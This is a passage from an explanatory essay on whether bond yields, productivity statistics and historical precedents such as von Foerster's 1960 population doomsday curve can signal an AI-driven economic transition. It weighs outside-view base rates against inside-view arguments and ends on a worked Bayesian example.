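Real interest rates have risen in recent years, but apparently not because of AI news. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, study the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that would hold once temporary disturbances pass. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four such estimates over three-day periods around major AI news and found that the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

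Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, find an effect in the same direction using a different method. They examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Randomly chosen dates in the same years would produce a result this strong within 15 trading days about 4 percent of the time, and within 30 trading days 13 percent of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

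Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and hardly changed around the other 13. So investors seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues predict.

In the simplest economic model, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Neither reading is plausible when the effects are added up over 30 releases. If the effects lasted, the first reading implies that expected growth fell by about 1.5 points while professional forecasters were raising their estimates. The second implies that investors put the yearly chance of an extreme outcome at 3 percent or more in 2022, then lowered that estimate as AI models improved.

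The economists Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron offer another explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When growth speeds up, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. The economists estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year could lower yields by about 0.7 points. A 0.1-point fall in yields would then need only about 0.014 points of extra growth. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 0.4 points, close to the half-point rise in productivity forecasts.

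The match may be a coincidence, and other prices fit this explanation less well. If government debt had become safer, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen, and the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the insurance cost, and the gap, if anything, narrowed slightly around the releases that brought good news. They also discuss the possibility that AI profits go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which may be relevant here, finds that yields fall when a company releases a model that it keeps under its own control, but rise after the release of models that anyone can download and run. This could be because open models spread the profits more widely, though there are other possible explanations.

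A future rise in interest rates would be ambiguous evidence of a transition too. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI capital spending will total $7.6 trillion over five years. Borrowing on that scale can push up rates whether or not the data centers transform the economy. Matthew Klein, who writes The Overshoot, notes that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, which was not a transition.

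Share prices are even harder to interpret. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by 80 percent between November 2022 and late July 2026, led by AI-related firms. But Chow and colleagues point out that a transition could raise or lower share prices, since higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. And investors don't need to expect a transition to pay more for shares in a company with growing profits. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chip designer Nvidia moved unusually for long around the model releases.

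Bond and share prices are also weaker evidence than they look because they reflect the opinions of investors, who read the same reports about chips, coding agents and test scores as everyone else. If yields jumped because AI progress had impressed investors, someone who already knew about that progress would learn little from the jump about whether a transition was coming.

### Whether the economy would give any warning

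The main objection to tests like these is that economic data might lag behind changes in AI. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper under the same title, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a commenter argued that self-accelerating machine intelligence would be "almost by definition invisible in present data" and would show up in the economy only afterward.

This objection is strong against Nordhaus's dates, because he extended slow trends in straight lines. Suppose AI now earns 1 percent of national income, the elasticity is 1.25, and effective AI computing grows 7.5-fold a year, roughly the current growth of chips multiplied by that of algorithms. The formula above then gives AI a share of 1.5 percent after one year, 10 percent after six and 80 percent after fifteen. A straight line through the first year would reach 80 percent in about 160 years. These inputs are optimistic,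 since AI's present share of income is smaller and its computing may not keep growing so fast. But the example shows that a straight-line forecast for a small, fast-growing sector can be wrong by more than a century.

The example depends entirely on the elasticity. If it were 0.8 instead of 1.25, AI's share of income would shrink by about 40 percent a year, no matter how impressive the technology was. This is Nordhaus's central point, and the objection does not rebut it. Even a superintelligent machine has to produce things people want, and many need land, energy, materials and physical work.

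The data can also lag because firms that adopt a major new technology first spend time and money on training, reorganizing and replacing equipment. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises. Horwich describes this pattern as J-shaped and sees similar frictions already appearing with AI.

### Weak links

How far in advance the economy would show signs of a transition depends on how quickly machines can take over the last tasks that need people. The economist Charles Jones and others call these tasks weak links because they limit growth across the whole economy, just as bottlenecks limit progress in automated AI research.

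The table shows the most that output could rise if AI did some share of the economy's work at no cost and the people who used to do it moved to the remaining tasks. It excludes the effects of any new ideas or investment.

| Share of work automated | No task can replace another | Elasticity of 0.5 between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× |
| 80% | 5× | 25× |
| 95% | 20× | 400× |

Automating half of all work over 20 years would add 3.5 to 7 percentage points to annual growth. That would be extraordinary by modern standards, but well short of a transition. Growth of 30 percent a year for 20 years would raise output 190-fold. For automation alone to produce that increase, machines would have to do 93 percent of all work if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and 99.5 percent if no task can replace another.

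These limits could be too generous or too strict. An accountant can't quickly become a nurse or an electrician, so gains would come more slowly than in the table. Innovation also creates new tasks, some of which people may do better than machines. But AI could help to design robots for the physical work, and Nordhaus notes that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared. Rapid growth is also easier to reach for a few years than to sustain. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating about half of all work within five years would be enough for growth of 30 percent a year over that period.

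Weak links slow a transition, and they also make today's ordinary productivity statistics more informative about whether one is near. If machines take over work one task at a time, productivity should rise noticeably years before growth reaches 30 percent. Someone who expects this might see a 60 percent chance of statistics as ordinary as today's if a transition is less than ten years away, and a 95 percent chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.63, which lowers a 10 percent probability of a transition within ten years to about 6.6 percent. But someone who thinks AI will have little effect until it can do nearly everything would put both chances at 95 percent, so ordinary statistics would not change their estimate.

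## How have such signs fared in the past?

We can check such guesses against history only roughly. People have announced runaway growth that never came, and when the one transition that economists lived through began, the best economists expected growth to stop.

### A date for infinite population

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They calculated that world population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

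Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food until their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the limits of its environment. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k)

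The solution is a hyperbola:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Roodman later fitted the same rule to world product, with B in place of 1/k. Under this rule, the population becomes infinite at the date t₀. To estimate the constants, von Foerster and his two co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another, and chose the curve with the smallest squared errors. They found k = 0.990, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years.

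Because k is almost 1, world population in billions is about 179 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes half of the remaining time. The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by only 7 percent.

The three also calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Newer data don't support this. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that the hyperbola fits only from 1700 to 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030. The number of people added each year quadrupled around 1693. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve that would have become infinite in 3130, so on these figures Elizabeth's prediction would have been wrong by more than a thousand years.

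A curve can fit three centuries of data well and still leave the date at which it reaches infinity uncertain. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had fitted data up to 2000 with that date set at 2030, 2040 or 2050. The value of k rose from 0.88 to 1.14 to compensate for the later dates, and none of the three fits was clearly wrong.

### Thirty good years

At first, the hyperbolic forecast consistently beat demographers' own projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The table compares the years in which population passed each billion with the value of the 1960 formula.

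| Year | World population | 1960 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 1999 | 6 billion | 6.8 billion |
| 2011 | 7 billion | 12 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | over 40 billion |

The acceleration had ended long before the forecast failed. Population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, whereas the growth rate of a hyperbola keeps rising. The formula gave only 1.6 percent for 1963, so the real population was pulling ahead of it. Between 1974 and 1987 the population grew by 1.7 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in the formula, but its lead lasted until the 1990s.

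This probably explains why writers disagree about when the forecast broke down. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), dates the failure to about 1993, when total population fell behind the forecast. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates it to the late 1970s, about when the growth rate fell behind. The growth rate is the better guide for someone watching for a transition, because a total can stay on a hyperbola for three decades after the feedback behind it has stopped.

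### What broke the curve

The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the forecast rested on a misunderstanding of what drove population growth (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). The population grew because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine helped more children survive, not because families were having many more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen is kinder, saying that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

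Critics in 1960 objected mainly to the formula's prediction of an infinite population. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That is true, but the formula doesn't reach a nine-month doubling time until mid-2025, 18 months before the predicted end, with some 120 billion people alive. The argument would therefore have ruled out almost none of the predicted growth. Demographers had a better reason for doubt in the rich countries, where birth rates had been falling since the late nineteenth century. Like the nine-month argument, the objection that AI can't improve without limit is correct but doesn't show how far AI can improve.

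Von Foerster may not have meant his 2026 doomsday date seriously. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that he did not really believe it and was using the equation to make a point about population growth. The article ends by proposing that people halve the birth rate. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. People may have heeded the warning, but Spears thinks birth rates would have fallen anyway, even without the coercive programs in China and India.

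Replacing one curve with another has not worked much better. Early in the twentieth century, biologists applied the logistic curve, which levels off, to human populations, but Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel concede in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* that it was "found wanting". Yakovenko's formula predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Popular Science puts the present population at around 8.3 billion, above that peak, though Yakovenko fitted his formula to a data series that runs slightly lower. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

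Other extrapolations have also reached infinity. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Grace notes that extending the economic growth of the thousand years before 1950 gives an infinite economy in the late twentieth century. These forecasts and von Foerster's did not fail independently, because population, coal output and economic output grew together and slowed for related reasons. Li and colleagues observe that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software.

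### The automation scare

In the early 1960s, many Americans thought machines were about to make most workers unnecessary. Unemployment had reached 7.1 percent in May 1961, factories were installing computer-controlled equipment, and productivity was growing faster than before the war. In March 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It said that computers combined with self-regulating machines had almost unlimited capacity to produce and would need less and less human labor, and it called for a guaranteed income.

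The AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected even more from the technology than those who feared mass unemployment, though he did not share their fear. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Congress set up a national commission, which published *Technology and the American Economy* in 1966. It found that output per hour had grown by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with about 2 percent in the decades before. Much of the difference came from farming, and outside farming growth had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent. The commission concluded that machines were changing which jobs people did, but that unemployment had been high because total spending in the economy had grown too slowly. By the time the report came out, a tax cut and military spending had brought unemployment below 4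 percent. Productivity growth did not take off, and after 1973 it fell by about half.

The observations were correct, but they had an ordinary explanation that few people had ruled out. Today's falling labor share and the productivity growth of the past few years also have ordinary explanations that few people have ruled out. The scare is a weaker precedent for coding agents, because Simon's forecast was about what machines would be able to do, and testing the computers of the 1960s on a sample of ordinary office work would have shown how far they were from doing it.

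### The new economy

The second American episode was one of optimism. Productivity growth had averaged about 1.5 percent a year since 1973, and after 1995 it rose to between 2.5 and 3 percent. Computer prices were falling faster than before, companies were spending heavily on equipment, and inflation stayed low even though unemployment was at its lowest in a generation. Many economists and investors concluded that information technology had permanently raised the economy's growth rate. Few expected anything like a large economic transition, but the signs were much the same as today's.

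The sceptics had a good case. Robert Gordon, in *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), found that the lasting part of the productivity speedup was in the production of computers and other durable goods, and that the rest of the economy was in an ordinary boom. Gordon was too pessimistic about the next few years, when shops and other businesses that used computers also became more productive. But the improvement faded around 2005, and productivity growth fell back to about 1.5 percent a year. Computers had raised the level of productivity but had sped up its growth for only about a decade.

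Investors also relied on an outdated growth figure. In 1998, the US Department of Commerce repeated the common claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly thirteenfold a year. *Internet Growth: Is There a "Moore's Law" for Data Traffic?* (2001), by Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but only about doubled each year afterward. Telephone companies had laid cable for the faster rate, and many went bankrupt. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

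The mistake was harder to notice because doubling every year was still extraordinary growth, and the internet did become as important as its promoters expected. Anyone who looked only for evidence of the internet's fast growth would have found plenty, but none of it showed whether a change in economic growth was permanent or temporary.

### What people saw in the industrial revolution

Ignoring signs of this kind is also risky, because observers can miss a real transition, as economists did during the Industrial Revolution. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's steam engine went into commercial use. He thought trade and the division of labor could make a country much richer, but that it would eventually acquire all the wealth its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would both be low. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population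 would keep pressing on the food supply. David Ricardo, writing in 1817, expected farmers to move on to worse and worse land until rents and food prices left too little profit for anyone to invest. He thought machinery and imported grain could delay this but not prevent it.

The economic historian E. A. Wrigley defends the three economists in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010). Food, cloth, timber, heat and the work of animals all came from the land, and in such an economy growth makes further growth harder. Coal removed this limit because it supplied heat, and later mechanical power, without taking up fields or forests. All three economists knew about coal but did not see that it changed the conditions their argument depended on.

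They also had very little data. Nobody measured national income regularly, and Britain held its first census only in 1801. Twenty years earlier, the philosopher Richard Price had argued that the population of England had been shrinking since 1688. In fact, it grew by more than half between 1688 and 1801.

Better statistics would not have made the Industrial Revolution much easier to detect early on. Nicholas Crafts, in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), estimates that income per head grew by 0.17 percent a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 0.52 percent from 1800 to 1830. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had earlier put these rates at 0.52 and 1.61 percent. On Crafts's figures, income per head rose only about 7 percent in the first forty years, a gain small enough for a single bad harvest to hide.

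Cotton stood out among British industries. Crafts estimates that its output grew about 6 percent a year in the 1770s and almost 13 percent in the 1780s, a rate that would double output in under six years. Its share of British industrial output rose from under 3 percent in 1770 to 17 percent in 1801. Cotton was the kind of sign Hanson's account suggests looking for, a small sector already growing at a future rate. Some people noticed. In 1814, the merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years was almost beyond belief. But his remark was about past growth and was not a forecast, and the whole economy never grew as fast as cotton had.

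Malthus made the same kind of mistake as von Foerster, in the other direction. Each described the past fairly accurately at about the time the past stopped being a guide to the future. The classical economists' silence about the Industrial Revolution is also a reason not to be too reassured if today's economists see no transition coming. But this is only one case, and the Industrial Revolution took generations. A transition that took a decade would be harder to miss, especially now that governments publish national accounts every three months.

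### How well technology trends hold up

Trends in single technologies have a much better record than curves for the whole world. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tests several formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. For each technology, it fits the formulas to the data available at a past date and compares their predictions with what followed. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time, did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially.

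Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk that drifts downward, and tested this on 53 technologies. In its simplest form, the result is:

typical error = V × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here V is the size of a typical year's surprise, τ is the number of years forecast, and m is the number of years of data. The first term comes from future surprises and the second from not knowing the true trend. With V at 0.15 and ten years of data, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of 1.5 after five years and 2 after ten. In practice the errors are somewhat larger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

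A forecast accurate to within a factor of 2 is useful for a technology whose cost falls tenfold in a decade, so it is reasonable to expect chip prices to keep falling for some years. But both studies cover technologies with long records, and Farmer and Lafond left out those whose costs had not clearly fallen. Technologies that looked promising and then stalled are therefore less likely to be in the sample.

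None of these trends led to a transition either. The tests support extrapolating at a constant rate, but not forecasting that the rate will keep rising.

### Forecasts of AI since 2020

Since 2020, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In August 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict results on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. Steinhardt reported the outcome in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and about 50 percent by 2025, but a Google model reached 50.3 percent in June 2022. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57 percent, and the result was 67.5 percent. However, they overestimated progress on making image classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering.

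AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was another surprise. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Christiano had put the chance at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, at 16 percent or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at the gold-medal level.

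Extrapolating the earlier trend also underestimated progress. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the time horizon would have grown from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to 2 hours and 40 minutes in February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5 hours. Even a doubling time of four months would have given only about 7.5 hours.

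Forecasters have sometimes overestimated how quickly AI would be adopted. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That autumn, AI wrote half of the new code at Google, and in May 2026 it wrote a little over 80 percent at Anthropic. The forecast was too early by at least eight months, even at one of the companies where AI writes the most code.

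These examples suggest that AI passes tests sooner than people expect but changes workplaces later, which would fit the gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's records of real work. But there are only a handful of examples, and the surprises on tests all came from the same language models. Someone who had predicted how well those models would do at mathematics would have got most of these questions right.

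### Choosing the cases

A rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's shows how much depends on the choice of cases. If an alarm has proved right s times out of n, and we start with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that the next one is right is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The results for several lists that a reasonable person might draw up are:

| Past alarms counted | Right | Total | Chance the next is right |
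|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 1960, automation, the new economy | 0 | 3 | 20% |
| The same, plus Adams and the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil | 0 | 6 | 13% |
| The first list, plus the cotton boom | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| Automation, the new economy and the cotton boom | 1 | 3 | 40% |

The last list leaves out von Foerster because the forecast was about population rather than output, and perhaps not serious. The first leaves out cotton because nobody in the 1780s used it to predict a new growth mode. Both choices are defensible, and together they double or halve the answer. The uncertainty is larger than that, because historians remember dramatic failures, such as a doomsday predicted for a specific date, better than the surely many booms in small industries that came to nothing.

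The past alarms also lacked the most specific of today's signs, since nobody in 1960 or 1999 could point to machines that did part of the research needed to build better machines. The record suggests that fast-growing industries, investment booms and good years for productivity often mislead people, but it can't provide a false-alarm rate for a sign that has appeared only once.

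## How should few historical cases be weighed against current trends?

The history of economic growth contains too few transitions to estimate reliably how often they happen, and the most specific of today's signs has no precedent. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much to rely on a few loosely similar cases and how much on an argument about what is new. Psychologists call relying on past cases the outside view and relying on the argument the inside view.

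The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped introduce the terms, explained them with his own experience. In the 1970s, he and several colleagues were writing a school course in Israel. Based on their progress so far, they expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one colleague, who knew of similar teams, how those teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the course.

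The outside view did better because there were many such teams and nothing made this one special. With an economic transition, it is unclear whether there are many similar past cases and whether the present case is special.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what to compare AI with

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts from their late 2008 dispute about how to view self-improving AI. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the best ones to itself and plans to take over most industries. An investor would need convincing that this could work, because tools often improve one another for a while, but such runs usually end quickly. Hanson counts at most three in history that had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

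Hanson's test case is the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help a team build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools don't seem to have made it unusually productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thinks this is because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

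Yudkowsky would instead compare AI with the first animal brains and the first human brains, because he thinks farming "sets too low a standard". He cares most about how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents but didn't change the brains that had the ideas, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system that has them.

Hanson wants forecasters to use abstractions that have worked on many past cases, such as economists' concepts of innovation and growth. Yudkowsky answers that a process with a new kind of cause has no fair reference class, because whatever the old cases had in common may be missing from the new one. He defends only a "weak inside view", which reasons from causes to rough conclusions, such as that progress should speed up, but not to dates or growth rates.

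Hanson counts three successes but not the failures, so his cases don't give a base rate. Three successes among thirty sets of self-improving tools would be a rate of 10 percent, while three among thirty thousand would be 0.01 percent, and nobody has listed all the sets. Yudkowsky's conclusion is hard to test because almost any speed-up would fit it. A weak inside view can also miss a bottleneck, just as Kahneman's team missed whatever held it up for eight years.

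Events since 2008 have partly supported both views. AI has advanced through enormous spending and small improvements by many thousands of researchers, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a breakthrough by a small team. But METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of its own AI, and Engelbart's team never achieved anything like that.

Bayes' rule can combine both views. The outside view can supply the starting odds, and the inside view helps to estimate how probable each sign would be if the new mechanism works and if it doesn't.

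### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, sets starting odds with as little information as possible. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Davidson treats the search for AGI since 1956, when the field began, as a series of trials that might each succeed. If the first trial has a 1 in m chance of success and n trials have failed so far, then in the simplest version:

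chance of success within the next k trials = k / (m − 1 + n + k)

If each year of AI research counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036, after 64 years without it from 1956 to 2020. But the rule also implies that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving in the field's first year, which is absurd. Davidson prefers a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based on how often people have reached other ambitious goals, such as proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. This lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4 percent. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 would make it 9 percent, and 1 in 1,000 would make it 1.5 percent.

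Counting only years ignores how much effort people put in each year. Davidson therefore also counts trials in researcher-years and in computing power, both of which have grown so fast that a recent year contains far more trials than an early one. Epoch AI explains how the three ways of counting lead to a central estimate of 8 percent by 2036. With other plausible inputs, Davidson gets anything from 1 to 18 percent.

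Critics object that research doesn't consist of separate trials with equal chances. Davidson grants that the assumption isn't literally true but finds that it can approximate other reasonable starting points. A bigger limitation is that the method ignores what AI can do. Six years have passed without AGI since 2020, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent in the version that counts years. Yet in those years AI went from completing lines of code to writing most of the code at its developers' companies. Such an estimate makes sense as a starting point, but a forecaster still has to update it on present signs of an intelligence explosion.

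In his Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, Davidson weighs two historical trends. Income per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Over ten thousand years, however, growth in gross world product has accelerated. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the accelerating trend for the distant future.

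The steady growth trend has less support from theory than its long history suggests. Most models produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. If the value is slightly different, growth either dies away or accelerates without limit. Davidson is about 75 percent confident in models like the one Charles Jones published in 1995, in which growth has been steady because the number of researchers has kept rising.

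### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the starting probability of an intelligence explosion should be low. Defenders of the hypothesis expect AI's intelligence to grow exponentially or faster until it exceeds ours by about as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that would need many excellent reasons to be credible. AI's current fast improvement would have to continue through several orders of magnitude, and rapid growth often slows down long before that, as population growth did.

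One reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad also points out that computer chips kept doubling in capacity every two years only because companies put in more labor and money. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

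A good reply is that, on the chip figures, ideas got harder to find too slowly to stop a fully automated loop from accelerating. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled about 21 times over that period. Keeping up the pace took eighteen times as much research, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore yielded about five doublings of capacity, well above the one that such a loop needs to accelerate.

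Chips are an unusually favorable case, though. The chip figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose results for the whole American economy imply that doubling research effort yields only about a third of a doubling in productivity. Whether diminishing returns would prevent an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how steep they are in AI research, and estimates for that field fall on both sides of the threshold.

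Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Any particular lottery result has a chance of one in many millions, yet we believe a single newspaper report of it because a newspaper would almost never print that exact number by mistake. If the starting probability of an intelligence explosion is 1 in 1,000, evidence with a joint likelihood ratio of about 1,000 would raise it to even odds. Ten independent signs with a ratio of 2 each would be enough, though in practice it is very hard to find ten that are independent.

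Whether a growth rate is extraordinary also depends on what it is compared with. Growth of 30 percent a year would be ten times today's rate, but by Open Philanthropy's figures the growth rate has risen tenfold twice before. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside claims about economic growth, calling them contentious but worth serious consideration. A large economic transition would require much less than the growth in intelligence that Thorstad doubts, because the economy could grow very fast if there were many machines no smarter than people.

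Thorstad mainly criticizes arguments that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers made before anyone could measure AI's contribution to its own development. Such measurements now exist, which somewhat weakens his objection that evidence is missing. But they cover little more than a year, and Thorstad is right that a year of fast progress doesn't show how long it will last.

### Counting the same evidence twice

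Some of the arguments for a transition rely on the same theory, that more researchers produce more ideas. In Open Philanthropy's account, this theory explains past acceleration. It also provides the equation for AI that improves AI. If the theory is wrong, both arguments fail.

Suppose five arguments for a transition all depend on the theory, which has a 50 percent chance of being right, and each also depends on a separate premise with a 60 percent chance of being true. Each argument then has a 30 percent chance of being sound. If the five were independent, the chance that at least one is sound would be 83 percent. Because they share the theory, the chance is 49 percent, and adding more arguments of this kind cannot raise it above 50 percent.

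Evidence for the theory itself would strengthen all five, and some of it doesn't depend on fitting a growth curve. Kremer compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the people had died out. We would expect this if larger populations have more ideas. But the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, when China and India had many times more people, so population size alone doesn't explain which country grows first.

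A forecaster can use the growth record as a count of past transitions or as support for the theory of ideas. But a forecaster who raises the odds of a transition for both reasons counts the same jumps in growth twice.

Rising investment may explain part of both the speed-up in AI progress and the growth in chip sales. Someone who has already counted the spending as evidence might therefore give the speed-up a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3.

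Forecasters can share a source in the same way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that asked AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to predict AI's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate at the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3.

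Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original trend. All three groups had probably extrapolated much the same trend, so their agreement provided little more evidence than a single forecast. On May 8, METR's measurement for Claude Mythos Preview came out at 3 hours and 6 minutes, almost eight months early.

Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic.

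If n equally good forecasters make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are worth 1.9 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two.

### A worked example

Suppose a transition has a 3 percent chance of beginning in a given decade. Two transitions in 26.5 doublings imply roughly this chance for ten years of ordinary growth if transitions come at random. Suppose also that there are three signs, such as the scale of AI investment, the speed-up of AI progress and AI's growing share of AI research, with likelihood ratios of 3, 3 and 2. These ratios are guesses, chosen to show how the combination works.

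If the signs are conditionally independent, the joint ratio is 18. Starting odds of 3 to 97 become 54 to 97, a probability of 36 percent. If investment is the only reason for the speed-up, the first two signs count as one, the joint ratio is 6, and the probability is 16 percent. The table also shows a case of partial overlap, in which the second sign has a ratio of 1.5, and results for a starting probability of 30 percent.

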